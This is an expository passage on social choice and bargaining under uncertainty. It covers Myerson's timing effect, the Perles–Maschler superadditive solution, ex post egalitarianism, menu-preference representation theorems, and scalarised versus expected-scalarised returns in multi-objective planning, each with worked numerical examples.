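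The egalitarian rule reacts more strongly. In state 1, Alice cannot get more than 3, so the rule picks (3, 3), even though Bob could have had 4. In state 2, it again picks (3, 3), even though Alice could have had 4. A milder version picks (3, 4) in state 1 and (4, 3) in state 2, but this is the plan that failed the test, and it gives each person 3.5 on average.

Agreeing early therefore helps Alice and Bob under all these rules except the sum rule, but only if the agreement binds them. The early plan gives Alice 2 in state 1. Applying the same rule again once that state is known would raise her payoff to 2.17 under the Nash rule or 3 under the egalitarian rule, so she would have reason to ask for new talks. Under the sum rule, new talks would change nothing.

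### Myerson's timing effect

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid such conflicts. Let f be a rule that picks one vector from every convex set with free disposal. The rule is *linear* if, for any two sets S and T and any probability p,

f(pS + (1 − p)T) = p f(S) + (1 − p) f(T).

The left side is the early choice from the average set, and the right side is the expected result of choosing late. Myerson proved that any linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal vectors must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted total of payoffs with the same non-negative weights in every problem.

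The proof resembles that of the common-weights test, with problems in place of states. For each set S, take all the changes x − f(S) that lead from the chosen vector to another vector x in S. Pool the changes from every problem. If x − f(S) and y − f(T) are in the pool, linearity means that mixing them in the proportions p and 1 − p gives

[px + (1 − p)y] − f(pS + (1 − p)T).

A weighted average of two changes in the pool is itself a change within an averaged problem, so the pool is convex. Pareto optimality means that no change in the pool makes everyone better off, so the pool contains no vector with all positive entries. A convex set like this must lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The direction of that boundary gives non-negative weights under which no change in the pool raises the weighted total. Under these weights, f(S) therefore has the highest weighted total in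 S, for every S.

The theorem leaves open what happens when several vectors tie for the highest total. For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* that the linear rules satisfying a weak Pareto condition are exactly the utilitarian rules with an "egalitarian tie-breaking". This cannot mean always picking the tied vector with the most equal payoffs, because that rule is not linear. With equal weights, suppose the tied vectors run from (0, 2) to (2, 0) in one state and from (3, 1) to (4, 0) in another equally likely state. The most equal choices are (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1), but the tied vectors in the average set run from (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 0), and the most equal one is (1.5, 1.5). Taking the midpoint of the tied segment is linear, because the midpoint of an average of parallel segments is the average of their midpoints.

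Fixed weights require someone to decide how much a point for Alice counts against a point for Bob. If Alice's payoffs were measured in units a tenth of the size, her numbers would be ten times as large, and the same weights could pick a different outcome. The relative utilitarian rule avoids this by rescaling payoffs so that each person gets 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at their best achievable outcome, then maximizing the sum. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) derives this rule by keeping three of Nash's axioms and replacing the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a weakened form of linearity.

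This rule is not fully linear, because rescaling within each state can change the weights. Suppose one of two equally likely states offers (10, 0), (6, 0.6) and (0, 1), along with lotteries over them. Alice's best payoff is 10 and Bob's is 1, so the rescaled totals are 1, 1.2 and 1, and the rule picks (6, 0.6). If the other state swaps their roles, the rule picks (0.6, 6) there, and each person expects 3.3. But if the rule is applied to the average set, where both have the same best payoff, each of them gets 5. In the running example, the ratio of the rescaled weights stays between 1/3 and 3, so the rule gives 4.5 whether it is applied in each state or to the average set.

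Myerson's other theorem weakens linearity to *concavity*, which requires only that the early choice give everyone at least as much as they expect from the late choice. Myerson proved that if a Pareto-optimal rule is concave and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian. As Kıbrıs describes the independence condition, if people agree on a vector and then find that some other vectors are unavailable, they should keep the agreed vector if it is still available.

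The egalitarian rule is concave because, if Alice and Bob can each get 5 in one state and 2 in another equally likely state, they can plan for an expected 3.5 each before the state is known, and the average set may allow them more. The argument for fixed weights no longer works under concavity, because the early choice may be better than the average of the late ones, so the pool of changes need not be convex.

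The Nash rule satisfies the independence condition but is not concave, so people who use it can disagree about when to settle. Suppose one state lets Alice and Bob split 10 points in any way, and another equally likely state offers only (8, 2) or less. If they wait until the state is known, the Nash rule gives (5, 5) in the first state and (8, 2) in the second, for an expected payoff of (6.5, 3.5). If they settle beforehand, they choose from the average set, whose frontier runs from (4, 6) to (9, 1), and the Nash rule gives (5, 5). Alice therefore wants to wait, while Bob wants to settle now. Under the egalitarian rule, both want to settle now, because waiting gives them an expected 3.5 each and settling gives them 5 each.

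### A rule under which nobody gains by waiting

Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, designed a rule to prevent such disputes. They observed that achievable payoffs are often expectations about uncertain events, so the set changes as the uncertainty resolves, and people can gain or lose by delaying an agreement. Under their rule, no one ever prefers waiting for a new set to agreeing immediately.

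Calvo and Gutiérrez (1994), in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, list its five axioms for two people with the disagreement point at (0, 0):

- The chosen vector is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling one person's payoffs rescales that person's result in the same way.
- If the problem is symmetric, both people get the same payoff.
- Each person gets at least as much from S + T as from S and T separately. This is *superadditivity*.
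- Small changes in the set lead to small changes in the result, at least if the set's frontier has no horizontal or vertical parts.

Exactly one rule satisfies all five. In a polygon, it assigns each edge of the frontier a length of √(ab), where a is Alice's gain and b is Bob's loss along that edge, and chooses the point that splits the total length in half. For a curved frontier, an integral replaces the sum. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by ten multiplies every length by √10, so the halfway point stays at the same place on the frontier. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing the scale of her payoffs with Bob's.

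Calvo and Gutiérrez also describe the rule as a series of concessions. Alice starts at the end of the frontier that is best for her, Bob starts at the other end, and they move towards each other. At every moment, the ratio of what each person is offered to what that person gives up is the same for both.

A short proof for polygons shows that nobody gains by waiting. The frontier of the average set consists of the edges from all the states, scaled by probability and sorted from flattest to steepest. Alice's payoff is her payoff at Bob's end of the frontier plus her gains along the first half of its length. Choosing late uses the same total length, made up of half of each state's frontier. An edge with length √(ab) gives Alice a = √(ab) × √(a/b), so flatter edges give her more per unit of length. Choosing early uses the flattest edges across all states, so she gets at least as much as she would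 by waiting. The same argument applies to Bob, starting from the other end of the frontier, where the edges are steepest.

In the running example, the Perles–Maschler rule picks the midpoint of the sloping edge in each state, (2.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 2.5), so waiting gives Alice and Bob an average of 4 each. The average set has two sloping edges of equal length, so the rule picks the corner between them, and agreeing early gives them 4.5 each. In the example where Alice and Bob disagreed about when to settle under the Nash rule, the Perles–Maschler rule gives (6.5, 3.5) whether they settle before or after the state is known, so neither has a reason to prefer one over the other.

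Myerson's theorem implies that a rule like this must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, since it is concave but neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. If Alice and Bob can split 10 points in any way, the rule picks (5, 5). If Alice's payoff is then capped at 6, the frontier runs from (0, 10) to (6, 4) before dropping vertically, and the rule picks (3, 7), although (5, 5) is still available. Dropping from 5 to 3 is a large loss for Alice when the options removed were ones she was not going to use, though someone who thinks lost options should count as lost bargaining power will accept it.

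The rule also does not extend to larger groups. Perles (1982) proved in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* that the axioms are incompatible for three people. According to Calvo and Gutiérrez, the conflict arises even without the continuity axiom. With three people the frontier is a surface, so its pieces no longer have the single order from flattest to steepest that the short proof above relies on.

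Calvo and Gutiérrez instead extend the idea of gradual concessions. At every moment, people's gains are proportional to the reductions in the most each could still get. This gives a definite result for any number of people when the frontier is smooth enough, but it no longer guarantees superadditivity. Pallaschke and Rosenmüller (2007), in *A superadditive solution for cephoidal bargaining problems*, generalize the rule to a class of polytopes called cephoids and keep superadditivity on part of that class. For three or more people, the fully general rules that avoid disputes about timing are therefore utilitarian or egalitarian, unless one gives up another axiom, such as symmetry or scaling.

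### Fairness after the state is known

An egalitarian may reject the comparison that makes early agreement look better, because it uses expected payoffs rather than the payoffs people end up with. The plan behind (4.5, 4.5) gives Alice 2 in state 1 and Bob 2 in state 2, so one of them is certain to end up with 2. Choosing the egalitarian point after the state is known gives them both 3 in either state.

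This reply leads to a different way of scoring plans. Each state has an *equally distributed equivalent*, the payoff that would be as good as that state's actual distribution if everyone received it, and a plan's score is the average of these payoffs over the states. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) gives axioms for this family of rules and identifies the extra axiom that makes them averse to inequality ex post.

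The result depends on how strong the aversion to inequality is. If only the worst-off person counts, (2, 7) is worth 2 and (3, 4) is worth 3, so the plan with the dominated expectation (3.5, 3.5) is better. If the equivalent is the geometric mean, √(xy), then (2, 7) is worth about 3.74 and (3, 4) about 3.46, so the efficient plan is better. Concern for ex post equality therefore justifies giving up 1 point per person in expectation only if it gives enough weight to the worst-off.

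*Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms* (Prettenthaler, 2008) raises the same objection to an example of Myerson's. Two people can either take (4, 4) for certain or toss a fair coin between (0, 10) and (10, 0). Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result equitable, since one person ends up with nothing.

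Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, also questions the value of the coin. An arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people might toss a coin, as the Nash rule recommends. But for an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility, the toss is worth the average of the two allocations, so it cannot be better than both. Peitler suggests that coin tosses appeal to us for other reasons. People may care about being treated alike, a coin is a convenient way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favorite. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks the reader to imagine the coin being tossed in secret. If a secret toss has no appeal, the value came from the procedure, and the model should include that value in the payoffs.

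Prettenthaler also shows what ex post fairness costs, with an example about disaster relief. A disaster has a probability of 5%. If the authorities never equalize incomes, two people get (500, 1000) without a disaster and (1000, 400) with one. Equalizing gives (500, 500) in either case. An egalitarian who looks at expected payoffs compares these two plans:

| Plan | Expected payoffs | Lower expected payoff | Expected payoff of the worst-off person |
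|---|---|---|---|
| Never equalize | (525, 970) | 525 | 495 |
| Equalize only after a disaster | (500, 975) | 500 | 500 |

An egalitarian who ranks plans by the lower expected payoff prefers never to equalize. But if the disaster happens, the worst-off person has 400 and could have 500 with equalization, so the same egalitarian would want to abandon the plan. An egalitarian who ranks plans by the expected payoff of whoever turns out worst off prefers from the start to equalize after a disaster, and sticks to that plan. Utilitarians who weight everyone equally prefer never to equalize, both before and after the disaster.

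An egalitarian can therefore be consistent over time by judging outcomes ex post. Prettenthaler distinguishes this consistency from linearity, the stronger requirement that ex ante and ex post evaluation agree. It is linearity that leads to utilitarianism. However, ex post egalitarianism sometimes overrides what everyone prefers in advance, as in the choice between (4, 4) and the coin. Prettenthaler concludes that a society that puts the worst-off victims first cannot also let people take whatever risks they like, for example by leaving disaster insurance entirely to individual choice.

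John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 describes the same conflict without mentioning timing. If individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences over prospects, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. An egalitarian has to give up one of these conditions. Maximizing the lower expected payoff respects unanimity but is not expected-utility maximization, while maximizing the expected payoff of the worst-off person is expected-utility maximization but can violate unanimity. (When people assign different probabilities to the states, unanimity itself becomes harder to interpret.)

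The objection is weaker when the entries are one person's scores on different criteria. If Alice gets 2 on one criterion and 7 on the other, nobody is worse off than anybody else. She may still dislike uneven results because the criteria work together, as when a meal needs both rice and something to go with it. A weighted total then doesn't match her preferences even within a single state, and she should score whole outcomes before averaging them.

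## Comparing two acts by their average sets

An authority dividing farmland has to compare whole acts, each with its own average set. Act f is *at least as good* as act g if, for every vector in g's average set, f's average set contains a vector at least as high on every criterion. Equivalently, g's average set lies inside the dominated region of f's. Fayard and colleagues use the same rule to compare achievable sets in a known state. Anyone who wants more on every criterion would choose from the better set, whatever their priorities.

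If f's achievable set dominates g's in every state, f's average set also dominates g's, because for any plan for g, f has a plan that does at least as well in every state. The converse is false. For instance, if the running example is treated as one act with lotteries available, its average set contains (4.5, 4.5) and so dominates that of an act that yields (4, 4) for certain. But the running act can't achieve (4, 4) in either state, because its first score is at most 3 in state 1 and its second is at most 3 in state 2.

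The rule also assumes that the person who benefits is the one who picks from the set. In Hamel and Löhne (2017), *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, an opponent does the picking. One player chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the player pays the opponent these amounts in two currencies:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
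| Row 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Row 1 costs less than row 2 in column 1 and more in column 2, so a column-by-column comparison cannot rank any two lotteries over the rows. Hamel and Löhne compare the sets of expected payments that the opponent could bring about. The player now wants a set with a small dominated region. Under this rule, choosing row 1 with probability 1/3 is better than choosing it with any higher probability, but lotteries that choose it with probability 1/3 or less are not ranked against each other.

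### The test with weights

Suppose the average sets are closed, bounded and convex, as they are when lotteries are available in the finite case. Then f is at least as good as g exactly when

Σ p(s) max{w·x : x in F(s)} ≥ Σ p(s) max{w·y : y in G(s)}

for every list w of non-negative weights. Each side is an act's expected best value under w, which equals the support value of its average set.

If for every y in g's average set, some x in f's average set is at least as high on every criterion, then w·x ≥ w·y for any non-negative weights w, so f's support value is at least as high as g's.

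For the other direction, suppose g's average set contains a vector y outside the region D dominated by f's average set. D is closed and convex, so there are weights w and a number c that separate it from y, with w·z ≤ c for every z in D and w·y > c. No weight can be negative, because D contains vectors with arbitrarily low scores on any criterion, and a negative weight would push w·z above c for some of them. So g has a higher expected best value than f under the non-negative weights w, and the inequality fails.

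Only f's set has to be convex for this proof. If f's set isn't convex, the test can pass even though dominance fails, for example when f's set is {(0, 10), (10, 0)} and g's is {(4, 4)}.

Hamel (2015), in *Stochastic Orders, Multi-Utility Representations and Central Regions*, treats this as one case of a general construction. For any family of scoring functions, one set ranks at least as high as another if its best score is at least as high on every function in the family, so a smaller family ranks more pairs.

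### When neither set dominates

Many pairs of acts stay unranked. For example, neither the running act nor an act that yields (6, 2) for certain dominates the other. The running act offers at most 5 on the first criterion, and the sure act offers too little on the second. The sure act has the higher expected best value when the weight on the first criterion is more than 5/3 times the weight on the second.

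Restricting the weights can rank the acts. If everyone concerned agrees that neither criterion counts more than 1.5 times as much as the other, the running act is better under all the remaining weights. If they agree only on a limit of 2, the acts are still unranked. When there are two criteria and the average sets are polygons, it is enough to compare the acts at both ends of the permitted range of weight ratios and at each ratio within it where either act's best corner changes.

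Another way to compare the acts is to put probabilities on the weights and average the support values. Let t be the weight on the first criterion and 1 − t the weight on the second, with t equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The running act then scores 4.625 and the sure act 4. This calculation suits an authority that doesn't know a citizen's priorities but expects the citizen to know them when choosing. If the citizen had to choose a plan before learning t, the running act would be worth 4.5, its value at the average weights, so being able to choose after learning t adds 0.125.

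The ranking depends on the probabilities. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 3/4 and 1, the sure act ranks higher, with 5.5 against 4.75. An authority with no basis for choosing a range or a distribution can still discard every act that another act dominates and leave the rest unranked.

### Preferences over menus

There is an axiomatic case for averaging over weights. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone booking a dinner months ahead may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to one with only fish or one with only steak. A person who already knew which dish they would want would have no reason to want the other on the menu.

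Kreps's axioms require a consistent ranking of menus in which a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Also, if adding some items to a menu is worth nothing, adding them must still be worth nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. People who satisfy these axioms act as if they gave each menu x the value

V(x) = Σ max of U(b, k) over all b in x,

where the sum runs over a list of possible future tastes k. (Economists call these tastes "subjective states", but they are not states of the world.) The tastes are not unique. Suppose someone choosing among menus made from three dishes always prefers the longer menu. This person could have three tastes that each value a different dish at 1 and the others at 0. They could equally have three tastes that score the dishes (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3).

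Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries over prizes. They define the mixture λx + (1 − λ)y of two menus as the set of all lotteries λb + (1 − λ)c with b in x and c in y. This is a weighted Minkowski sum, the same operation that averages two achievable sets whose states have probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Their axioms for the case where flexibility never hurts are:

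- *Weak order.* The person ranks all menus consistently, with ties allowed.
- *Continuity.* A small enough change to either menu does not reverse a strict preference.
- *Nontriviality.* The person strictly prefers some menu to some other.
- *Independence.* If the person strictly prefers x to y, they also strictly prefer λx + (1 − λ)z to λy + (1 − λ)z, for every menu z and every λ above 0 and up to 1.
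- *Monotonicity.* A menu is at least as good as any part of it.

A ranking satisfies all five exactly when it has the form

V(x) = ∫ max{U(b, k) : b in x} μ(dk),

where every taste k is an expected-utility function and μ gives non-negative weight to groups of tastes. The original theorem also covered people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for instance to avoid temptation. Christopher Chambers found an error in the proof, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) published a correction under the same title. Without monotonicity, the theorem needs a stronger continuity axiom. With monotonicity, the five axioms are enough.

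The maximum in this formula is the menu's support function. A lottery assigns a probability to each prize and a taste assigns a utility to each, so a lottery's expected utility is the sum of its probabilities weighted by those utilities. Independence and continuity make the person indifferent between a menu and its convex hull, and a closed convex set is determined by its support function. Ranking menus therefore amounts to ranking support functions. Averaging two menus also averages their support functions, so independence makes V linear in them. A standard theorem of Riesz then turns a continuous linear rule of this kind into an integral over tastes. Because a larger menu never has a lower support function, monotonicity makes μ non-negative.

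For convex sets of payoff vectors, the value of a set is the integral of its support values over lists of weights, with respect to a measure μ. If dominated vectors add nothing to a set's value, only non-negative weights count. One average set then dominates another exactly when every value of this form ranks it at least as high. Agreement requires dominance because μ can be concentrated on any single list of weights. The dominance rule therefore keeps only the comparisons on which everyone who values sets this way agrees, and any one of them could compare the remaining pairs using their own μ.

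However, μ does not determine how likely the person thinks each taste is. Doubling the utilities of one taste and halving its probability leaves every V(x) unchanged. An authority that wants to average over citizens' weights therefore has to get its probabilities from elsewhere and also decide how to scale one citizen's weights against another's.

### Is independence reasonable?

Dekel and colleagues defend independence in two steps. The first is the usual argument. Suppose a coin decides whether someone will choose from menu x or menu z. If they prefer x to y, they should also prefer this gamble to the same gamble with y in place of x, because the two differ only when the coin selects x or y. The second step is to treat the gamble over menus as equivalent to the mixture of the menus. Someone whose later choices satisfy expected utility would pick the same items either way, so it should not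 matter whether the coin is tossed before or after they choose.

The main objection is to the second step. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2005) describes a coin toss that decides between a seafood restaurant, with tuna or salmon, and a steak restaurant, with filet mignon or ribeye. Choosing from the mixture means naming a fish and a steak before the toss. Many people would prefer to see the result first, to avoid thinking hard about a meal they may never eat.

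A numerical case makes the loss concrete. Say menu A has a single item worth 4, while menu B is worth 4 to someone who picks without thinking and 6 to someone who first works out their tastes, at a cost of 1. A person who sees the coin first gets 4 from A and 5 from B, or 4.5 on average. A person who must plan ahead gets 4 without thinking, and also 4 with thinking, since ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 − 1 = 4. Ergin and Sarver replace independence with a weaker axiom, on which a menu is at least as good as any mixture of it with a menu that is no better. With some further conditions, the person then acts as if choosing how much to think:

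V(x) = max over μ of [ ∫ max{U(b, k) : b in x} μ(dk) − c(μ) ],

where each μ stands for a way of thinking and c(μ) is its cost.

Dekel and colleagues can reply that their argument is normative. It concerns someone who plans without effort and is fully rational except for not knowing every situation that might arise. That seems a fair standard for an analyst with a computer, but a poor description of a farmer who would have to plan for ten kinds of weather. Under Ergin and Sarver's formula, the value of an average set is at most the average value of the achievable sets, so averaging the sets first can undervalue an act for someone who doesn't have to plan until the state is known. In that case it is safer to value each state's set separately and average the values. Nehring (1999) studies acts of this kind, which assign a set of opportunities to each state, and derives the maximization of expected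 best utility without merging the sets.

### When expected totals are the wrong measure

A more serious problem is that comparing average sets assumes that only the expected total on each criterion matters. Suppose a person values an outcome at the smaller of its two scores. The running act gives this person at most 3 in either state, while an act that yields (4, 4) for certain gives them 4. They therefore prefer the certain act, but the average sets rank the running act higher. Worse, the plan that produces the average (4.5, 4.5) gives this person 2 in both states, the least any plan gives.

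Average sets can also make an act look worse than it is. A person who values only the larger score gets 7 in each state from the running act and so prefers it to a certain (6, 6), although (6, 6) dominates the whole average set. Expected vectors can make an act look too good if a mix of two outcomes is always worth at least the average of their values, and too bad if it is always worth at most that average. Both errors disappear only if value is a weighted total of the scores, plus perhaps a constant.

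The menu axioms don't prevent this mistake. A prize in Dekel and colleagues' model can be a complete outcome such as (2, 7), and mixing menus preserves the whole lottery over prizes. Someone who values each outcome by its smaller score can therefore satisfy every axiom. The analyst makes the mistake afterwards, by replacing a fair lottery between (2, 7) and (7, 2) with its expected vector, (4.5, 4.5).

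Researchers in multi-objective planning have names for the two ways of calculating. A *return* is the total payoff vector from one run of a plan, and u is a function that turns a vector into a single value. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, define them as follows:

- *Scalarised expected returns*, or the utility of expected returns: u(E[R]). Average the returns, then apply u.
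- *Expected scalarised returns*, or the expected utility of returns: E[u(R)]. Apply u to each return, then average.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give an example in which the two criteria favor different choices. The value of (x₁, x₂) is log x₁ + log x₂, so a higher product is better. Three options with the returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce their figures:

| Choice | Utility of expected return | Expected utility of return |
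|---|---|---|
| First or third option | log 9 | log 9 |
| Even lottery between first and third | log 25 | log 9 |
| Second option | log 16 | log 16 |

The lottery is best if we average the returns first, because its expected return is (5, 5). The second option is best if we judge each return separately, although it does not have the highest weighted total under any choice of weights.

The second criterion also makes planning over several stages harder, because the best next step depends on what the person already has. Suppose the person starts with (1, 1) and can add (8, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 8), which gives the returns above. Someone who starts with (2, 0) would get products of 0, 15 and 16 from the same options, and should take the third. The backward recursion for average sets would need to include the payoffs accumulated so far in each position.

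### Which criterion applies

Several papers choose the criterion by the number of runs. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), for example, recommends the utility of expected returns when a user's utility comes from many executions of a plan, and the expected utility of returns when it comes from one. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the choice on whether we care about the outcome of each run or the average outcome over several. The second wording is safer, because many runs alone don't justify using the utility of expected returns. A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of patients, but, as *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out, each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, not the average patient's.

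Averages are the right measure when payoffs from many runs add up before anyone uses them. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Fayard and colleagues recommend the average set for social aggregation, where the total combines the choices of many citizens. The runs must also be reasonably independent. When farms share a drought, their harvests that year do not average out, however many farms there are.

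One way to test whether comparing average sets is safe is to ask whether the person, in the decision they actually face, would be indifferent between (4.5, 4.5) for certain and a fair coin toss between (2, 7) and (7, 2), and then to ask the same about other pairs of outcomes and their midpoints. If the person is always indifferent, the comparison is safe. A farmer who can store surplus rice and wine for years might well be indifferent, while a farmer whose crops spoil by winter might not. If the reason for averaging is that payoffs pool over many runs, dominance between average sets remains valid even if u is not a weighted total, as long as u never falls when a score rises.

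Sometimes both criteria matter in the same decision. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three toxic tasks for a month. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day, and again at around 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, that worker typically receives 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Giving the task to the next most skilled worker for part of the month lowers that total, but exposes the second worker to 28 in a day. Choosing a schedule by daily doses alone, or by monthly totals alone, overlooks one of the two dangers.

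Kim and colleagues handle such cases by applying one or more value functions to each return, taking expectations, and only then combining the results. The same order of steps fixes the comparison of average sets. If an analyst suspects that the smaller score itself matters, they can add it to every achievable vector as a third criterion before averaging. The running act's four plans then give (3, 5, 2.5), (4.5, 4.5, 2), (3.5, 3.5, 3) and (5, 3, 2.5), and the sure act gives (4, 4, 4). The running act no longer dominates the sure act, so the two are unranked until someone decides how much the smaller score counts. Within the running act's set, (3.5, 3.5, 3) is now efficient, although it looked wasteful on its first two scores alone.

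## How the average set moves with the probabilities

The running example has so far assumed that its two states are equally likely. If state 1 has probability p instead, the four plans have these expected vectors:

| Plan | Expected vector | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | (4 − 2p, 3 + 4p) | (3.6, 3.8) | (3, 5) | (2.4, 6.2) |
| a in state 1, b in state 2 | (7 − 5p, 2 + 5p) | (6, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) | (3, 6) |
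| b in state 1, a in state 2 | (4 − p, 3 + p) | (3.8, 3.2) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.2, 3.8) |
| b in both states | (7 − 4p, 2 + 2p) | (6.2, 2.4) | (5, 3) | (3.8, 3.6) |

As p rises from 0 to 1, each vector moves at constant speed along a straight line from the plan's payoff in state 2 to its payoff in state 1. The vector for the plan "a in state 1, b in state 2" moves fastest because its two payoffs are the furthest apart.

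If lotteries are available, the average set is the parallelogram with these four corners. One pair of sides is state 1's segment scaled by p, and the other is state 2's segment scaled by 1 − p, so changing p changes the sides' lengths but not their directions. The frontier therefore always has one stretch where gaining a point on the first criterion means losing a third of a point on the second, and another where it means losing 3 points. As state 1 becomes more likely, the 3-point stretch gets longer and the other gets shorter.

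With equal weights, the best total is 9 in both states, so the average set's best total is 9 for every p. With the weights (1, 3), the best total is 23 in state 1 and 13 in state 2, so the average set's best total is 23p + 13(1 − p) = 13 + 10p.

### Linearity in the probabilities

The same calculation works for any number of states. Write h_s(w) for the support function of the achievable set in state s. The support function of the average set is then

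h_p(w) = Σ p(s)h_s(w),

which is linear in the probabilities. A closed convex set is determined by its support function, so for convex achievable sets the whole average set is linear in the same sense. If r = λp + (1 − λ)q is a mixture of two priors, then

E_r F = λE_p F + (1 − λ)E_q F.

Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 can therefore use p = 0.5. Without lotteries, the right side can contain extra vectors, for the same reason that splitting a state can add vectors.

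This linearity depends on the chooser learning the state before acting. Someone who must commit to a or b beforehand gets an expected equal-weight total of 7 + 2p from a and 9 − 2p from b. The larger of these is 9 at p = 0 and p = 1 but 8 at p = 0.5, so its graph is V-shaped. Learning the state is therefore worth 1 point at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.9.

### How far the set can move

To bound the effect of a mistake in the probabilities, we need a distance between sets and a distance between priors. For sets we use the Hausdorff distance again (the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set). Pichler shows that for closed, bounded and convex sets it equals the largest gap between their support functions,

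d(A, B) = max |h_A(w) − h_B(w)|,

over all lists of weights w of length 1, including negative weights. For priors we use the *total variation distance*, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one prior into the other:

τ = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|.

Suppose the achievable sets are convex, and let D be the largest Hausdorff distance between any two of them. Then

d(E_p F, E_q F) ≤ τD.

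To prove this, we fix the weights w. Changing the prior from q to p moves a total probability of τ from some states to others. Moving probability from state t to state s changes the best weighted total by h_s(w) − h_t(w) per unit, which is at most D in size. The total change is therefore at most τD for every w. With two states, the change is exactly (p − q)(h₁(w) − h₂(w)), so the bound is an equality.

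In the running example, the two states' segments are √20 ≈ 4.47 apart. This is the distance from (2, 7), the point on state 1's segment furthest from state 2's segment, to (4, 3), the nearest point on state 2's segment. Changing p by 0.1 therefore moves the average set by about 0.45.

This slightly overstates what the chooser can gain or lose, because the gap of 4.47 occurs at weights proportional to (−1, 2), and nobody who wants more on both criteria gives either one a negative weight. For non-negative weights that add up to 1, the best totals in the two states differ by at most 4, so changing p by 0.1 changes the best expected total by at most 0.4.

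Without lotteries, the set can move further. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the vector (4.5, 4.5) moves to (4, 5), and no other vector in the new set is closer to (4.5, 4.5), so the set moves by 0.71. In this case, the set moves by at most τ times the largest distance between a vector in one state's set and a vector in another's.

With many states, the bound τD can be much too loose. Suppose there are ten kinds of weather from driest to wettest, neighboring kinds have achievable sets at most 0.5 apart, and the extremes are 4.5 apart. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one kind to the next shifts the average by at most 0.05, but τD is 0.45. A better bound multiplies each piece of probability by the distance from its old state's set to its new state's set, and adds up the results.

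The achievable sets may be estimates too. If each convex set is off by at most e, these errors add at most e to the error in the average, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (Aswani, 2017) proves a related result, that sums and multiples of estimated sets converge to the right sets if the estimates converge and stay within a fixed bounded region.

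But a small error in a model's parameters can cause a large error in its sets. In Aswani's example, the set is {1} when a parameter θ is positive, {−1} when it is negative, and the interval from −1 to 1 when it is zero. Each set contains the values of x between −1 and 1 that maximize θx. If the true θ is zero, an estimate of 0.001 gives a single point instead of the interval. An analyst who records only people's predicted choices can therefore get a very different set from a tiny error in θ, but the set of available choices does not depend on θ.

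### Which plans stay efficient

The common-weights test of Arieli and colleagues does not depend on the prior. So when lotteries are allowed and there are finitely many states and options, the same plans are efficient whatever the probabilities of the states, as long as they are all positive.

This may seem surprising, since a gain in an unlikely state counts for little. Suppose p = 0.1, and take the inefficient plan "b in state 1, a in state 2". Switching to the other option in both states changes the expected vector by

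0.1 × (−1, 3) + 0.9 × (3, −1) = (2.6, −0.6),

which lowers the second score. But the chooser can switch in state 2 with a probability of only 1/9. The change is then 0.1 × (−1, 3) + 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.2, 0.2), an improvement on both criteria. A lottery lets the chooser scale down the change in the likelier state until the two changes balance.

Without lotteries, this isn't possible, and the probabilities can affect which plans are efficient. At p = 0.1, the four expected vectors are (3.8, 3.4), (6.5, 2.5), (3.9, 3.1) and (6.6, 2.2), and none dominates another. The third plan, which gave (3.5, 3.5) at p = 0.5, is inefficient only when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, inclusive.

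Someone who ranks vectors by a weighted total can choose a plan without knowing the probabilities, by taking the best option in each state. Someone with a target needs them. For the earlier target of an expected second score of at least 4, with lotteries available, the plan with the highest expected first score changes with p:

| p | Best plan | Expected vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | a in state 1; a with probability 5/7 in state 2 | (4, 4) |
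| 0.4 | a in state 1; b in state 2 | (5, 4) |
| 0.5 | b with probability 1/3 in state 1; b in state 2 | (4⅔, 4) |

All three plans are efficient for every p strictly between 0 and 1, but each meets the target exactly for only one value of p. If p is below 1/4, no plan meets the target.

### When a probability reaches zero

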